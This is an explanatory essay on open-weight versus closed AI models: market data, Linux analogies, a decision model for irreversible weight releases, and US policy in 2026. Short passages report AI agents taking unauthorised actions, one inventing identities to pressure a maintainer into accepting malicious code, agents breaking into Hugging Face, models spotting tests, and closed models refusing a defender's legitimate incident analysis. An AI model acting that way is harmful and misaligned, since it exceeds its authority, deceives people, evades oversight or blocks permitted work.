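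How much the lag matters depends on the work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. A law firm might pay a good deal for that difference, while the insurer with routine letters might not notice it. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, says in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) that open-weight models are almost as accurate as frontier models on DevRev's tests of business tasks.

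The gap between open and closed models has widened at times. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using scores based on people's votes, puts the best closed model 0.5 per cent ahead of the best open one in August 2024 and 3.3 per cent ahead in March 2026. Zuckerberg published his letter on Linux in July 2024, when the gap was unusually small.

### Who uses open models, and what do they pay?

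The most detailed figures come from Vercel. Those for August are in Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vaughan-Nichols uses the August shares to compare average prices:

(86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) ≈ 7.8

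A token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much on average. Customers send harder work to the expensive models, so this figure doesn't compare equally capable ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that did, and they found open-weight models 70 to 90 per cent cheaper.

Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so its figures don't reflect discounts. For the July figures, it counted models as open-weight only if they came from one of four Chinese developers that serve their own models at scale: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The true open-weight share was therefore probably a little higher.

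Newer figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that also connects customers to many models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. The six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion, and one version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 65 trillion. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but not all Chinese models are.

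These services are only part of the market. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a developer or a large cloud, and people who run models on their own machines. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He cites an announcement by Fireworks, which hosts open models, that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised. At that rate, this part of Fireworks's business alone would handle more than 280 trillion tokens a week, which is more than OpenRouter's entire traffic.

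Surveys reach some people whom marketplace data miss, but they measure how many people use models, not how much they use them. SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026, according to Carey's *Mozilla Report*. Of those who used models, 29 per cent used only open ones, 21 per cent only closed ones and 50 per cent both. Mozilla signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, so it has an interest in favourable results, but it also published the unflattering ones on production use.

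An earlier survey found that 63 per cent of organisations used an open-source AI model, according to McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* says the survey, conducted with help from the Mozilla Foundation, covered more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. An organisation that used an open model for one small experiment would count the same as one that used only open models.

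Björkegren instead looked for investors' expectations in the yields on long-term US government bonds. He followed yields from 15 trading days before a model's release to 15 days after it, for 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Investors may think open models will spread the gains differently, or that companies will borrow to buy computers for running them. The results don't show that investors expect open models to win. The sample is also small, and the method assumes nothing else affecting bonds coincided with the release dates.

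### Zuckerberg's two forecasts

Zuckerberg predicted in 2024 that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but they were not. Stanford HAI's group of leading AI developers in March 2026 consisted of Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta introduced a closed successor to Llama the following month.

He also expected the release of Llama 3.1 to be a turning point, after which most developers would begin to use mainly open source. In December 2025, 17 months after the release, open-weight models still handled less than 10 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. They passed half in August 2026, so the forecast may be coming true about two years late, at least by volume among Vercel's customers. The survey results can't confirm this, because half of the developers used both kinds and the published figures don't show which they used more.

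Other companies' models account for most of this growth. UC Today reports that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama in February 2026 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. In November 2026, the Databricks AI Index, which covers thousands of businesses, listed Zhipu (also called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot as three leading open-weight suppliers and grouped Llama under "other".

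Llama's decline weakens Zuckerberg's forecast about Meta, but open models in general kept improving because other companies paid to train them. However, Mozilla found that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten for August, so customers who wanted to avoid relying on a few American companies now depend on a few Chinese developers for new models.

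That next model matters a great deal to customers who change models as often as Vercel's do. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life on the gateway is six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Such customers benefit less from the right to keep a downloaded model indefinitely than from a steady supply of new ones, which no licence guarantees.

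### Does competition spread control or move it?

Model developers have little hold over customers who can switch this easily. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40 per cent in April 2026 to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1 per cent to a quarter. Spending is much more concentrated than token use. Anthropic received 65 per cent of spending in July but handled 30 per cent of the tokens.

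Other parts of the industry have become more concentrated. Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips and develops its own open models, bought Hugging Face in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion, Gillin reports. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and is the practical place for most businesses to find and test one. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, reportedly for $7.5 billion.

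Nvidia can't take back files that people have already downloaded, and anyone whose licence allows it can publish the same weights elsewhere. But the owner of a popular catalogue can decide which models appear first and which chips they run on by default. The owner of a gateway may have more influence, because some gateways now choose the model, as a Databricks feature does for each coding task. A company that uses this feature no longer depends on one model, but it depends on Databricks to choose well without favouring its own commercial interests. Google's contracts with phone makers gave it much stronger control, since makers had no good substitute for the Play Store.

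Linux also moved profits from one group of companies to another. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, peteridah points out that the companies that made the most money from Linux didn't sell it. Companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook built their businesses on an operating system they no longer had to rent. If open-weight models follow that path, the main winners could be companies that use cheap models to sell something else, whether or not any model developer becomes dominant.

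Kelkar argues that open source freed developers more than ordinary users. In his view, sharing source code was a means that people kept using after its original purpose had faded, and nobody betrayed the free software movement. He sees the same risk in AI, where people who support open weights want them for different reasons. His colleague Ben Recht, for example, wants researchers to build language models outside the large laboratories, which requires people, data and computing as well as weights.

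The insurer is an example of Kelkar's point. Its programmers can switch models and hosts, but a customer whose claim the model misreads can't choose another model or even find out which one the insurer used. LeCun's argument that people need a variety of assistants is about people like this customer, and cheaper tokens for the insurer don't help them. Some users, however, gain control directly. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. But the broadcaster has people who can build models, so this example also partly supports Kelkar's point.

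### How a Linux-like shift would look

The conditions that helped Linux on servers are only partly present:

| Condition for Linux | Open-weight models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It did the same job, and customers could move cheaply | True for much routine work, less so for the hardest tasks |
| It ran on cheap hardware from many makers | Small models do; large ones need expensive AI chips |
| Demand was growing quickly | True: OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew 29-fold in a year |
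| Paid suppliers were divided and had little advantage in quality | They are divided, but have a lead of several months |
| Users' improvements went into a shared version | Rarely |
| Established companies adapted their products and sold support | Large clouds host open models, but 22 per cent of developers in Mozilla's survey still named a lack of specialised support |

The gap between volume and revenue for open models looks similar to that of Linux, which passed Unix in servers shipped years before it did in revenue. Lorica watched Linux displace Sun's Solaris and, in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* (2026), expects something similar in AI because open models need only be good enough and companies want control over systems they depend on.

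If he is right, the open-weight share of spending should keep rising, including on difficult work such as coding. There are early signs of this. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, yet they accounted for nearly all of the growth in the open-weight share of Vercel's spending in July.

If AI is following the path of Linux, spending on closed models should eventually fall in dollars and not just as a share, as Unix revenue did after 2007. That hasn't happened on Vercel's gateway, where total spending rose 37 per cent in July and spending on models not made by the four open-weight developers still grew by about 30 per cent. This growth doesn't rule out a Linux-like shift, since Unix shipments also grew throughout the late 1990s while Unix lost share. Such a shift should also lead more businesses to stop using closed models altogether,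 instead of adding open ones for cheaper work.

Customers could also leave expensive closed models for cheap closed ones, much as many Unix customers moved to Windows. OpenAI's average price per token on the gateway fell by 42 per cent in July, because 85 per cent of its added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. A fall in Anthropic's share alone would therefore not show that open models were winning.

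Lorica concedes that the AI market may end up looking more like phones than servers, with open models in the position of Android and closed models in the position of Apple's iOS. Open models would then get most of the use, while closed developers would make most of the profit. Vercel's August figures fit that outcome at least as well as they fit the early history of Linux.

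## What follows from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled?

Developers who release weights give up the chance to correct a mistake later. This matters little for most models, which can't do anything dangerous enough to justify withdrawing them. It could matter a great deal if people discover after a release that a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Nobody can recall old copies of Linux either, but Linux is a poor guide to that situation.

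### Who has to install the repair?

Suppose researchers find a flaw in Linux that lets attackers take over servers remotely. The maintainers publish a patch, and the owners of 900 out of 1,000 servers install it. The old version is still on the internet, but downloading it doesn't help an attacker take over the 900 patched servers.

Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to give expert help with biological weapons. The developer publishes a safer version, and 999 of them switch to it. The other person wants a weapon, so he keeps the old copy, and the people he might attack can't protect themselves by installing anything.

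Someone running a faulty copy of Linux is usually the potential victim and wants the repair, but someone running a dangerous model is the potential attacker and, as Seger and colleagues point out, has an incentive to refuse every safety improvement. Some faults in models do resemble flaws in Linux. For example, a hospital whose model confuses allergies with prescriptions will gladly install a better version. Criminals also use Linux, but it gives them little that another operating system wouldn't, whereas a model might supply expertise they lack.

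People can remove the safeguards that developers build into open weights. They can also run copies on private systems that nobody monitors, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. A licence gives developers little control because they can't easily enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

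A company that hosts a closed model can add a filter, block a customer or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. That interrupted customers' work, but the same power would let a developer stop a model that proved dangerous. It can't undo harm that has already happened, and it helps much less once somebody has stolen the weights.

### Release now or wait?

A simple example shows the value of being able to recall a model. A developer must decide what to do with a new model over two periods, each perhaps a year long. The public gains 10 in each period it can use the weights. The model has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case it causes a harm of *L* in the second period.

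| Choice | Period one | Period two if safe (probability 0.9) | Period two if dangerous (probability 0.1) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with recall possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Release, with no recall | 10 | 10 | 10 − *L* | 20 − 0.1*L* |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

An irreversible release is worth 15 if *L* is 50 and nothing if *L* is 200. Waiting is worth 9 in either case, so releasing is better when *L* is below 110 and waiting is better when it is above. A developer that could recall its weights would never need to wait, because releasing them would be worth 19 whatever the value of *L*.

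The example assumes that somebody finds out whether the model is dangerous during the first period, before any harm occurs. It also assumes that they would find out just as surely if the developer withheld the model. The second assumption is doubtful, because outsiders discover a good deal about a model only after they have it. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, it would only be postponing the same gamble. The example also adds up benefits and harms without regard to who receives them, and treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 200 as equivalent to losing 20 for certain, though many people would accept a certain loss of more than 20 to avoid that risk.

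Most important, the example assumes that nobody else releases a similar model. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent one in the second period, the public gets the second-period benefit and bears the risk whatever the developer does. Releasing now is still worth 20 − 0.1*L*, but waiting is worth 10 − 0.1*L*. Waiting therefore loses the first-period benefit of 10 and prevents no harm, however large *L* is.

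The mere chance that a rival will release can change a developer's decision. If that chance is one in two and *L* is 200, waiting is worth 9 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −0.5, while releasing is worth 0. Two developers who each expect the other to release will both release, although the result would be better if both waited. Özcan and colleagues describe the conditions for this problem, where one company can release a model after very little testing even though another considers it too dangerous to release openly.

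In an August 2026 essay published by Meta, Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples of biological or chemical misuse begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". This treats the risk as though Meta could recall a released model. Meta could keep its next model closed, but it couldn't retrieve Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open from people who had already downloaded them. His plan for Meta's directors to check each model before release could do more about this risk, if the checks are good.

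### How much harm does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that *L* should be the marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Under their test, an assessor names a specific threat, estimates the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties.

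The test can reverse a decision. If an attacker could cause a harm of 200 with open weights and 150 without them, the marginal harm is 50, and releasing the model is better than waiting. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed had not made this comparison, so it could not show how much risk open models added. The evidence was stronger for sexual images made without the subject's consent, which people were already producing with open image models.

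This is a better test than asking whether a model could ever help a criminal, since almost any useful tool could. However, it can fail if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten successive models each add 20 to the harm an attacker can cause. Each passes, because 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 18 is well above 9, but together they add 200. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a baseline from a fixed date in the past.

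LeCun thinks the dangers are "very widely overstated". In the June 2026 keynote that Belshaw transcribed, he compared restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century to control what people could read. He called such restrictions "medieval obscurantism" and said they endanger democracy.

His comparison points to a drawback of waiting that the two-period example leaves out. A government that decides who may use AI might keep that power after the danger has passed, so a restriction can be hard to reverse too. If this drawback reduced the value of waiting by 8, from 9 to 1, releasing would be the better choice until *L* reached 190. Nobody could recall every copy of a printed book either, and few people now wish that governments had kept control of printing.

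But a model, unlike a book, can do some of the work for its user. LeCun would probably reply that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, as he said in the same speech. He made an exception for mathematics and coding, where he said they can invent new things "a little bit". Attacks on computers depend on code, so his exception covers one of the dangers he dismisses. He also argued mainly against banning open-source AI, whereas Seger and colleagues propose limits only on some highly capable models, and perhaps only at first.

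### Theft and defence

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave two other reasons for doubting that closed weights are safer. The first was that foreign governments are good at espionage and could steal weights that fit on a small drive, so closing American models would mainly keep them from universities, small companies and others who would not steal them.

The risk of theft reduces the value of hosting a model, but not to zero. Suppose that *L* is 200 and a hosted model otherwise has the full value of a recallable release. A 30 per cent chance that somebody steals it and puts it to harmful use adds an expected harm of 0.3 × 0.1 × 200 = 6, which lowers its value from 19 to 13. An open release is still worth nothing. A spy agency would also have reason to keep stolen weights to itself, whereas a release makes them available to any criminal with a suitable computer. The argument about theft is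 strongest against people who would close models to keep them from the Chinese government.

Zuckerberg's second reason was that defenders need good models too. He argued that if everybody has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep attackers in check. The signatories of the July 2026 letter, which Nvidia published, make the same argument. They concede that modified versions of released weights are difficult to trace or reverse, but say that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that protections should address "real and demonstrated harms". That rule makes sense for harms that start small, but protections would come too late if the first demonstrated harm were an epidemic.

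The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the defenders' argument some practical support. Closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the analysis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender submitting real attack commands from an attacker. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the staff finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

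A closed developer could have helped if it had already checked Hugging Face's identity and relaxed the filters for it. Approving defenders in advance would meet part of the need without giving attackers the same model. But a small company might not know it needed approval until an attack was under way, and it would still depend on a supplier's permission during an emergency.

In biology, equal access helps defenders less. In the July 2026 statement Anthropic published, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Zuckerberg agrees that biological risk calls for humility, since there are few precedents, but notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He wants governments to control dangerous materials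 and approve new treatments faster. These measures would lower *L* for both open and closed models, and would be worth taking even if developers stopped releasing weights.

### Evidence of misuse

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as proof of safety. A year without such misuse is some evidence that that year's models were safe to release, but much weaker evidence about models with abilities that no earlier model had.

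Bengio and colleagues report that more evidence emerged in 2025 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses. A company can watch for misuse of its hosted service, but it can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so these analyses probably miss much of the misuse of open models.

Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Open models trail closed ones by months, so some 2026 open-weight models may have similar abilities. That is a reason to test them for these abilities, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them to develop weapons.

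The most alarming incidents on record in the summer of 2026 involved closed models. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), one agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, but it lets the developer change the model after an incident like this.

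Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is harder with open weights, because a government that waits for evidence of harm from a released model can then restrict later models but can't recall that one.

### Staged release and filtered training data

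Seger and colleagues recommend alternatives that keep some of the benefits of openness. A developer can give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get, without publishing the weights. It can also involve the public in decisions about the model, or release the model in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November, after saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

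Staging does well in the two-period example. Suppose the developer offers the model only as a hosted service in the first period, which gives the public 8 instead of 10, and then releases the weights if the model has proved safe. The expected value is

8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17

Offering the model only as a service at first is better than releasing the weights immediately whenever *L* is more than 30, and much better than keeping the model from everyone for a period. Customers lose some privacy and independence, but only until the weights are released. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2, which it offered as a service for about ten weeks before publishing the weights.

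Staged release depends on the first stage revealing the danger. A hosted model may look safe because of filters that don't come with the weights. Seger and colleagues therefore say that assessors must also consider how people could alter the model to misuse it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

Delaying a release can help even when a rival is sure to release an equivalent model later, provided defenders use the time. UK AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and repair weaknesses. It found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in those abilities that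 the institute had observed. If the lag stayed the same, open models would reach that level between August and November. In the rival case with *L* at 200, waiting loses 10, so it is worthwhile if the extra time lets defenders cut the harm by more than half.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The models had much less knowledge of the subject, resisted extensive attempts to restore it through further training, and showed no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool.

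Filtering dangerous material out of the training data suits open weights best, because the model never learns it and users have no safeguard to switch off. Filtering probably works better for biology than for cyberattacks. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but the skill needed to find and repair flaws in software is also useful to attackers. Amodei also considers research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training strategies promising for the safety of open weights.

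### What did the US government decide?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restricting open weights, PBS reported. The government considered restrictions again two years later over Kimi K3, when officials were worried about Chinese competition as well as safety.

According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, officials discussed sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. After technology companies protested, officials dropped these ideas for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive. Even while accusing Moonshot, Michael Kratsios of the White House said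 legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

On 4 August 2026, following an executive order in early June, the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing advanced models before release. Companies can volunteer a model for a government review of up to 30 days. The framework covers only closed models, and it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios relied on unnamed people briefed on the meetings, and the White House did not plan to publish the document. The same day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI.

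The government thus chose to test only models that a developer can still change or withdraw, which excludes open-weight models. This makes some sense if closed models acquire dangerous abilities first, since testing them gives early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But these tests don't show whether a particular open model is safe to release. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the tests to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

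A voluntary scheme was never likely to reach Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

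OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules mainly protect the largest companies. According to the New York Times, both companies pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, though their own statements are more moderate.

OpenAI releases some open-weight models itself. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published when it released such models in August 2025, says that AI should be available to the many and "not concentrated in the hands of the few". A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but do show the need for a national framework. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for a defined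 federal process to decide which frontier systems need a review, by what criteria and how quickly. It doesn't say whether open weights should face a stricter review than closed ones.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that his company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants action against large-scale distillation and tighter controls on chips for China, which would slow some of the leading open-weight developers without banning their models.

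Under Amodei's proposal, a developer would learn about the danger before making the choice it can't reverse, which is the reason to wait in the two-period example. The difficulty is that a rival might not take the test. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks the government might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because an engineered epidemic would threaten China too.
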